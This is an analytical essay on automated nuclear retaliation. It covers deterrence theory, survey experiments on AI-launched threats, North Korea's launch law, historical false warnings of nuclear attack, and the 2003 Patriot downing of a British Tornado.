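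A defender of automation can answer that *G* rises in a crisis. An enemy that expects to be hit within hours could save many of its own people by destroying some of the missiles first, so holding back looks much worse. As *G* rises towards *C*, the enemy starts to care whether the reply is 60% or 99% likely. Doubt about the reply is also greatest for a state with few weapons and only one person who can order their use. The premise is therefore plausible for a small nuclear power in a severe crisis, but much less so for a country with missile submarines at sea.

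Iran shows a different way deterrence can fail. The United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei even though the Revolutionary Guards had spent years preparing to fight on without orders from Tehran. Presumably the attackers expected missiles in return and thought they could withstand them. Automation can raise *q*, but it doesn't help if the reply is too weak to deter the attack.

A leader's reluctance to retaliate is harder to fix than the risk that a first strike kills the leader. A leader who survives a nuclear attack may conclude that retaliating would only kill more people, and an enemy may count on that. The doubt is greater when the threat is meant to protect an ally. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall French president Charles de Gaulle's question of whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

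### Schelling's commitment and Kahn's machine

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to make such a threat believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a party can gain power over an opponent by limiting its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the other side has the last clear chance to avoid a battle.

Automatic retaliation gives the enemy the last chance to avoid disaster only if nothing except an enemy attack can trigger it. If a fault or a forged warning sets it off, the missiles launch without the enemy having had any chance to prevent it, and the state has already given up its own chance to stop them.

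Schelling's other idea, the threat that leaves something to chance, supports automation less than it first appears to. He imagined two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip, until the other gives in. If raising the risk is enough to make an opponent back down, the reply doesn't have to be guaranteed, and an officer who might or might not fire would be enough.

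Schwartz and Horowitz think a machine still has an advantage over that officer, because a computer would not hold back from an irrational nuclear launch unless somebody programmed it to. They also acknowledge that people must design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it, so some of the doubt about whether a president would fire becomes doubt about whether he would arm the system. An enemy who thinks a president would never order retaliation might also think the president would never arm the machine.

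The machine may also fail. An enemy might hack it and then feel safe enough to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which some teams could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took the logic of commitment to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He described a doomsday machine, a computer connected to sensors and to a device that could destroy all human life. The computer would set off the device if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did very well on most of these criteria, but he rejected it because it was not controllable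 enough. Even if it made deterrence as likely as possible to work, a single failure would kill too many people, and too automatically.

Kahn also considered programming the machine to punish lesser offences. The United States would write a sort of criminal code for the Soviet Union, and any serious violation would end the world. He meant this to look absurd, but Schwartz and Horowitz later tested a smaller version of the idea.

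### Three experiments on automated threats

No state is known to have openly threatened another with a fully automatic nuclear launch, so the evidence on whether automation makes a threat more convincing comes mainly from surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

The scenario was set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to launch missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of either. In the human-controlled version, the decision stayed with Putin. In the automated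 version, AI would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's move. British and American intelligence confirmed that the automated launch system was on.

Each member of the public read one of these versions, while the MPs read both in random order. In the first survey, the automated version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence and its counterpart in the human-controlled version from the two later surveys, to make any difference harder to find.

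The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Expected chance of nuclear use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
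| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In a 2026 article about the work, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the public was over 13 points more likely to expect nuclear use when the threat was automated. The 13-point result probably comes from the second survey, since they mention over 1,000 citizens.

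Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which is unfamiliar and cannot be bargained with, and so leaned towards avoiding the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation worked more by giving MPs an excuse to back down than by frightening them. The effect is small in absolute terms, as nine points among 117 MPs is ten or eleven people.

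Making the threat explicit had a large effect on the public. In the first survey, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to those drawbacks.

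Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects of automation as modest and somewhat inconsistent, and note that many participants did not change their views. They also argue that NATO countries should not build such systems. The public believes that an automated system is more likely to fire by mistake. This belief could discourage a government from building one, but it could also make the threat more effective, because a target that fears an accident has another reason to back down.

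These experiments are careful, but they test something fairly different from Perimeter. Putin is alive and in command in every version, so they provide no evidence about decapitation. He is also protecting a conquest, whereas the usual argument for automatic retaliation is about surviving an attack. Finally, participants were given the fourth premise, because intelligence agencies in the scenario confirmed that the machine existed and was on, whereas a real government would have to persuade its enemies of that.

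### Could a guaranteed reply let leaders wait?

Perimeter's designers made a different claim, which does not depend on what the enemy knows. Yarynich argued that a leader who saw missiles on a radar screen could arm Perimeter and wait, instead of launching on a doubtful warning. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, the reply would still come. One of Thompson's Soviet sources told him the purpose was to cool down "hotheads".

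This makes sense because a leader should fire only if the probability of an attack exceeds *W* / (*W* + *L*), where *W* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake and *L* is the loss of the ability to reply. If *W* is nine times *L*, the threshold is 90%. If Perimeter saves nine-tenths of what waiting would otherwise lose, *L* falls to a tenth of its former size and the threshold rises to about 99%. The leader also now relies on impacts instead of warnings, and impacts are much better evidence of an attack.

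The best argument for Perimeter is that it gave leaders a reason to wait, but that reason came mostly from the bunker and the command rockets, which could survive an attack. Submarines or protected officers with advance orders give a leader the same reason. In the more detailed accounts, Perimeter left the launch to a human crew. A fully automatic version would have given leaders more reason to wait only if they expected the crew to refuse to launch.

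It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders would have waited. The Soviet Union kept the ability to launch on warning alongside Perimeter, and waiting would still have meant losing many missiles in their silos. The reassurance Perimeter offered could even have made leaders bolder earlier in a crisis. If they had armed it in response to a false alarm, it would have been active when an accidental explosion was most likely to look like an attack.

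### An American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build its own automatic retaliation system. Their *War on the Rocks* article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were reducing the time a president would have to respond. An enemy might come to believe it could cripple American command before anyone ordered a reply. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which would detect an attack and direct the country's forces according to decisions the president had made beforehand.

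The worry that leaders would have too little time to respond is legitimate, but it supports a more dangerous machine than the worry that they would be killed first. A system that only has to ensure retaliation after the leaders are dead can be slow. Like Perimeter, it can wait for nuclear explosions on home soil and then check whether anyone in command can still be reached. If the missiles must leave before the enemy's arrive, however, the system has to act on a warning, and it would save time by removing the minutes in which a person might notice a mistake.

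The United States also has alternatives. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike, which reduces the temptation to automate. If communication with submarines is the weak point, the United States can improve it. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could strengthen nuclear stability in other ways, wrote in 2021 that a human should always remain in the loop for targeting and the use of nuclear weapons. Soon after the automation proposal appeared, Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI.

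Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that better communications do not help a president who has six minutes and cannot decide. But that president can delay if the submarines and someone authorized to give the order will survive. The proposal is needed only if those arrangements fail, in which case the sensors and links feeding the AI may not have survived either.

### What to tell the enemy

An automatic trigger cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Moscow kept Perimeter secret from its main enemy, and American readers learned about it from Bruce Blair in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The secrecy is hard to explain if the purpose was deterrence, but it fits the designers' claim that the system was meant to calm their own leaders. Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) illustrates the general problem with a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and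 the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but this is a very bad move if the other driver isn't watching.

Announcing the system does not solve the problem, because a state would gain nearly as much from pretending to have a dead hand as from having one. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an adversary could not easily check the claim, since no government will let its enemies search the source code for weaknesses. They think an adversary might still believe the claim if the leader made it publicly, faced defeat, or was known to distrust the army. A reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to deter an opponent who is not fully convinced.

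Publishing the trigger also helps people who want to set the machine off, because it tells them what to fake. Keeping the trigger secret would avoid this disclosure problem, but a secret trigger does not deter. A state can avoid some of the problem by announcing which acts will bring a reply without revealing how the machine detects them. The enemy has to know, for example, that nuclear explosions on Russian soil will bring a reply, but it does not have to know where the seismic sensors are or what reading counts as an explosion.

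That compromise helps against forgery but makes the system harder to verify. It does little to stop someone from staging a real event to trigger the reply, because that person needs to know only what the forbidden act is. Many more groups could sink a patrol boat or bomb a headquarters than could stage a nuclear explosion, so a published trigger becomes more dangerous as the act it names becomes easier to carry out.

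### Paying for deterrence with false firings

The fifth premise is hard to test because nobody can count the attacks that a deterrent has prevented. Supporters can credit the machine for each year without an attack, but those years might have passed without one anyway. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a small yearly chance of the machine firing by mistake could cancel the benefit.

The features that make an automatic reply a strong deterrent also make it dangerous. By Schelling's logic, a system that nobody can stop deters best, because an enemy who knows there is an override can hope that someone will use it. But an override also lets people stop an accidental launch. If a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter, the state can keep the override, but then leaving the decision to a human officer would probably deter just as well. If only near-certain retaliation will deter,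 the state has to remove the override, and every false trigger will lead to a launch.

A ruler who fears a coup may still prefer to give launch authority to a machine rather than a general, because a machine has no ambition to replace him. A dictator with a small arsenal whose enemies openly plan to kill him may see automatic retaliation as the safer choice, at least for himself.

### North Korea's declared trigger

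North Korea closely fits that description. It has an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons (Han 2026, *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*), and Kim Jong Un has sole authority over their use. South Korea's military plans include precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring a nuclear strike if the command and control system over its nuclear forces "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". The strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", under an "operation plan decided in advance", to destroy the hostile forces, "including the starting point of provocation and the command". These quotations are from the English text on We Are The Mighty, a military news site. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as a way to deter a decapitation strike by showing that such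 a strike would not disable the country's weapons.

North Korea's condition for an automatic strike is much looser than Perimeter's. The attack can be conventional, Kim can be alive, and his command system needs only to be in danger. A missile that hit a communications bunker during a limited border war might qualify. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, another part of the law allows nuclear use when a strike on the leadership or nuclear command is merely imminent, though it does not make that use automatic.

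"Automatically" could mean that officers must carry out standing orders rather than that a computer fires, since the clause mentions a plan but no sensor or machine. On that reading, it would be a stricter form of pre-delegation, in which subordinates formally lose the freedom to decline. Outsiders do not know who decides that the command system is in danger, or how.

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had put automatic retaliation into its constitution. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* repeated a claim from *The Telegraph* that the revised text required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. Article 89 of the constitution, which covers nuclear command, does not contain that requirement. As translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic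 Posture* (2026), it gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. The outlets most likely confused the constitution with the 2022 law.

North Korea published the full constitution in November 2026, as Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), also describes Article 89 as granting a power to delegate.

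Under Article 89 Kim has to choose to delegate, so if a missile kills him before he does, nobody has authority under that article. The 2022 clause covers that case, if it is still in force. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the constitution only publicises wartime plans that are years old. The Institute for the Study of War treats delegation as a new development, and suggests that Kim may want to keep weapons usable once they are scattered across the country and cut off from the capital. Both could be right if the plans are old and the need for them has grown.

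As a deterrent, the 2022 law is a reasonable attempt to solve the disclosure problem. Kim has announced which act would bring a reply but kept secret the plan and the method of judging whether that act has occurred. South Korean and American planners cannot be sure that killing him would stop a launch, and that uncertainty might well deter them. But if war seems unavoidable, they also have a reason to try to destroy all the launchers at once instead of striking only the leadership. The published condition is also so broad that an attack not intended as a decapitation strike could meet it.

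## Misread triggers: false warnings of nuclear attack

A rule like North Korea's is meant to respond to an attack, but whoever applies it has to rely on instruments and reports. Between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems repeatedly gave false indications of a nuclear attack. None of these systems was connected to an automatic weapon, but enough is known about what the instruments showed to work out which kind of condition each false alarm would have satisfied: a warning trigger, an impact trigger or a loss-of-contact condition.

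The risk of acting on a false warning depends heavily on how much evidence the trigger rule requires. By the late 1970s the United States had both warning satellites and radars that tracked missiles in flight. Their data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack, and some also went directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference to compare what they saw.

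In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported that officers held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America, besides 3,703 routine conferences. Only four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

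A machine set to retaliate whenever officers suspected a threat would therefore have had 147 occasions to fire in eighteen months, and one set to wait for a threat assessment conference would have had four. A machine that waited for the final stage would have had none, but only because people had already rejected every alarm.

### Moon echoes, test data and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960, operators of a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a possible missile attack. The radar had begun limited operation five days earlier. It had a range of about 3,000 miles, so its designers expected echoes to return within a few hundredths of a second. Echoes from the moon take about two and a half seconds, but the equipment treated them as echoes from something much closer.

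The moon's radar echoes would have triggered a rule to respond to any radar detection. But *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system predicted no impact points, and that NORAD and Strategic Air Command both treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering. Wright (2015), *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives a more frightening version, in which the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, a senior NORAD officer called off the alert because the Soviets would not have attacked while their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. He may well have reasoned that way, but the missing impact points were already a good reason for doubt.

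The false attack in November 1979 was much more detailed. NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet strike when the test data appeared on its live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that the data had moved into the live system in a way that NORAD could never exactly reproduce, and corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Hart later learned that NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

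Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that NORAD's display did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had found none and the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish conclusively that the warning was false, and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

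A machine that relied only on NORAD's display would have registered a massive attack, while one that required both satellites to detect a launch and radars to track missiles would have registered nothing.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a test message that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

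At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter a few days later, describes the rest of the sequence. After six minutes, the same display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The alarm lasted 32 minutes, and the bomber crews stood down a minute later.

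A machine that waited for an impact, but took its data from the display showing 220 supposed impacts, would have registered that nuclear weapons had already hit the United States. A seismic or radiation sensor would have detected nothing, so an impact trigger is safer than a warning trigger only if it measures explosions directly.

NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings recurred. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, even though everyone now knew that the system could produce false warnings. A software change meant to catch the error had failed. NORAD then moved to backup computers, and engineers changed the test message so that it no longer included a missile count. They also gave NORAD its first display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

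### When the rocket is real

Requiring satellites and radars to agree would have ruled out the alarms of 1979 and June 1980. This check is less useful when someone launches a real rocket for a harmless reason. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for RAND, that such a launch can produce convincing signals on both kinds of sensor.

In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise. The launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended five minutes later, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A machine that fired before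 the impact location was known could have started a war over a training exercise.

The best-known case of this type occurred on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators could not identify a Norwegian rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. They alerted a general on duty, who passed the alert to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. The alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment a Russian president would use to authorise a launch. Norway had told Russia about the flight in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the missile forces' command centre, as the Jamestown Foundation reported in 1999, when a similar rocket flew without causing alarm.

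Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. A history page from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, describes a few minutes of nuclear tension, with Russian nuclear forces on alert. But Russia Matters has collected much calmer accounts. The Russian journalist Viktor Litovkin wrote in 1997 that officers at the warning station had quickly seen that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and posed no danger. He added that the incident had given missile-defence officers a chance to show Yeltsin their importance and delay a reorganisation. Another account in the collection suggests that Yeltsin might have mentioned the briefcase deliberately, to answer Western talk of Russian military weakness. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* says the Russian government has never officially disclosed the details, though the military maintained that the system had stopped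 the alarm at the right time.

The rocket could have set off a trigger that relied on radar warning, at least until its course was clear. It would not have met Perimeter's conditions as the more detailed accounts describe them, because nothing exploded and Moscow was still in contact with its forces. PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* considers the fear that a Russian dead hand might have launched missiles on the warning alone, and finds little hard evidence that any such system existed.

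### Petrov and the human safeguard

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new network of satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, who is often described as the man who saved the world, judged the alarm false.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line at that moment. High clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The explanation is an inference, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different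 angle.

Petrov's case is the strongest historical example against using a warning as the trigger. A machine that relied on the satellites alone would have received five reports of a launch from equipment that seemed to be working. Petrov doubted the reports mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes after launch, so at first the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence of a false alarm.

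Petrov made the right decision, but it is much less certain that he prevented a war. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while in other accounts he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Petrov recalled the General Staff calling him for information, so it may also have received the warnings automatically. Several higher command centres would have examined the alarm before anyone could order a launch. Specialists disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have launched missiles on a warning alone. On one account of Soviet planning, even a confirmed warning would have led only to a preliminary command to prepare the forces, which would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

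Petrov's main argument was also less reliable than it sounds, because it assumed that an American attack would begin with many missiles. An attack meant to kill the leadership might have begun with only a few. In 1995 Russian officers took a single rocket seriously, apparently because one nuclear explosion at high altitude could have disabled their electronics before a larger attack. If they had followed Petrov's reasoning, they would have dismissed it. The political climate could also have pushed Petrov in either direction, as relations with the United States were very poor in autumn 1983.

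In the American cases, people did better when they had independent data. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons officers rejected the June 1980 alarm: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. That is fair, but a well-designed program could have made the same three comparisons. The officers' advantage was that they could notice the problem without anyone having anticipated it.

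They were also following rules much of the time. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers upon any indication of a missile attack, whatever the other displays showed. This was in effect conditional authority with a very loose trigger, which was misread twice in four days. Little harm followed because the order was only to start engines. After June 1980, the officer's instructions under most conditions were to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

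One false alarm makes human judgment look less reassuring. According to former CIA director Robert Gates, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, though the hour fits June 1980 better. Brzezinski had sensibly waited for confirmation, but he seems to have believed the alarm before the other systems' readings changed his mind.

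Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks officials took too much comfort from these outcomes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of nuclear weapons accidents, he argues that they blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for problems that lay in the warning system's design. The same mistake during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led to something worse. Barrett adds that officers can take their time over a weak signal in calm periods, but when leaders expect an attack, they may treat a signal still unexplained by the deadline as evidence of one.

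Scepticism about warnings is also risky. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms make people ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers who handled the bad data so well could have recognised a real attack that began with bad data.

### False signs of an impact

Waiting for an explosion would have avoided most of these alarms. Sagan describes an early example from 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Nothing exploded at the predicted time, which was better evidence than the radar report. A test tape had simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two.

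But explosions and broken communications can also mislead. In the early 1960s the United States installed the Bomb Alarm System, a network of optical sensors near military bases and cities. Wainstein and colleagues write that it was meant to detect nuclear detonations, locate them and show the pattern of an attack. At the command posts, a green light meant that a sensor was working, yellow that it was out of order or out of contact, and red that it had detected a nuclear flash.

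On 9 November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. Sensors for detecting nuclear explosions should have turned yellow when they lost power, but two turned red, indicating an explosion, because of circuit errors. An actual attack might have looked roughly like this, with a huge blackout and two apparent nuclear explosions. The Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, put its command centre on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not. An impact trigger set to respond to one or two red lights would have fired unless it also required seismic evidence. A telephone call to either sensor's location could have established whether there had been an explosion.

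A loss of contact caused a false alarm on 24 November 1961. Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska lost its connections to NORAD and to the warning radar at Thule at the same time. The lines supposedly followed separate routes, so a chance failure of all of them seemed very unlikely. The command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft, and they started their engines. Officers then reached a B-52 bomber flying near Thule, whose crew reported no sign of an attack. All the lines in fact ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

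The 1961 failure would have met a condition based on losing contact with a warning station, but not one based on losing contact with the president, whom the command could presumably still reach. This matters for advance instructions like those of the Atlantic Command, which let a commander who had tried every line treat silence as evidence of an attack. In 1961 several lines failed together, so their silence was only one piece of evidence.

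Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber near Thule so that, if the early-warning station there went silent, the crew could report whether it was still standing. On 21 January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire after a crew member put foam cushions near a heating vent. It crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Six of the seven crew members survived. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

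Sagan argues that a slightly different accident could have looked very much like the start of a war. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close enough to destroy the station, the Bomb Alarm System would have shown a detonation at Thule, and headquarters would have lost contact with the station at the same time. The officers would then have tried to reach the bomber and got no reply. The aircraft meant to rule out a false alarm would have caused all three signs of an attack.

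Such an explosion was unlikely, because the bombs' designers had tried to ensure that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives would not set off a nuclear one, and at Thule they succeeded. But a machine set to fire on detecting both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact could have fired after a single accident, even if every sensor had worked correctly.

### What waiting for impact would have prevented

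The table shows whether the evidence in each incident could have met each of the three kinds of condition. "Yes" means it could have met at least a simple version.

| Incident | Warning | Impact | Loss of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echoes, 1960 | Yes | No | No |
| Relay failure, 1961 | No | No | Yes, with NORAD and Thule |
| Test tape and satellite, 1962 | Yes | No | No |
| Blackout, 1965 | No | Yes, two false signals | Only with some sensors |
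| Bomber crash near Thule, 1968 | No | No, but a nuclear accident could have met it | No, but the same accident could have met it |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Yes | No | No |
| Soviet exercise, March 1980 | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Yes | Only on a display | No |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Yes | No | No |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes | No | No |

Seven of the ten incidents could have met a warning trigger. Only the blackout produced a false signal from a sensor meant to detect explosions directly, and no incident met both of the other conditions. For a state determined to automate retaliation, this strongly supports a rule like Perimeter's over one that responds to a radar track.

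However, the comparison probably makes impact triggers look more reliable than they are. Warning systems have operated continuously for decades, and the American ones have left a fairly good public record. The Bomb Alarm System was in use for only part of the 1960s, and nobody outside Russia knows how often Perimeter's sensors have given a false reading. The list also includes only incidents that became famous or were declassified. It can show what kinds of mistakes are possible with each trigger, but it is poor evidence of how often each would go wrong.

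People can wait for an impact without giving a machine authority to fire. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) defend Winnefeld's proposal that a president who receives a warning should be able to order a delayed response. Forces would prepare to retaliate, but the delay would allow time for better evidence, such as a confirmed impact, and the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. This would have left ample time to identify the false warnings caused by the faulty chip, the sunlight and the Norwegian rocket.

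A delayed strike order works less well if contact fails during the delay. Falcone and colleagues expect other means of communication to remain available after a false warning, because no attack would have destroyed them. That would usually be true, but the relay failure of 1961 cut several lines without any attack, and a president who had ordered a delayed strike would need one of those lines to cancel it. The order would therefore be safer if it lapsed without a confirmed impact than if it went ahead unless somebody cancelled it.

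The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air soon after the Thule crash, which made another such accident much less likely. But bombers on the ground need time to escape an attack. A 1980 memorandum published by the National Security Archive explained to President Carter that the bombers' alert status now had to rise after any missile warning, however unlikely the warning later proved.

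## Misread triggers: weapons that fire automatically in self-defence

Unlike the Cold War warning systems, many of the guns and missiles that protect ships, bases and towns can fire automatically, and crews have used them in combat for decades. Their record is the best evidence of what happens when a military connects an attack detector directly to a weapon.

Weapons are usually given an automatic mode because people can't react fast enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* describes an American warship's layered defence. Missiles engage attacking aircraft 40 to 60 miles away, and heavy guns fire at whatever gets within 8 to 13 miles. Inside two miles, the crew tries to divert a missile with jamming and with chaff, clouds of reflective material that produce false radar echoes. At one mile, the only defence left is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute.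 A missile flying at nearly the speed of sound covers that mile in about five seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to spot it on a screen and get permission to shoot.

The other reason for automating these weapons is the number of targets they face. Israel's Iron Dome system fires small interceptor missiles at rockets heading for towns. According to Janes, a defence publisher, militants in Gaza launched 4,070 rockets at Israel in ten days in May 2021, nearly as many as in the whole 49-day war of 2014. The rockets came in barrages, and no crew could plot dozens of them at once by hand and choose which to shoot down.

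Weapons that fire automatically in self-defence usually let the crew choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve firing. The crew arms the weapon to fire on its own by switching it to automatic mode, in which a person can at most stop the computer from firing.

### One engagement, step by step

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning from a mission, and killed both of its crew. It was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war. A British board of inquiry reconstructed the engagement, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. It went roughly like this:

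1. The battery's radar began tracking the Tornado while the crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles.
2. The computer compared the track with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. The Tornado had just begun its descent towards its airfield, and its flight profile matched.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came.
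4. A symbol on the screen told the crew that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.
5. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, without asking anyone.
6. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The permission appears at the fifth step, but commanders had written it beforehand, and its scope depended on the second step. They had authorised the crew to shoot at anything the computer labelled an anti-radiation missile, though nobody had authorised shooting at a Tornado. The people who set the criteria for that label had therefore largely settled what the crew could attack.

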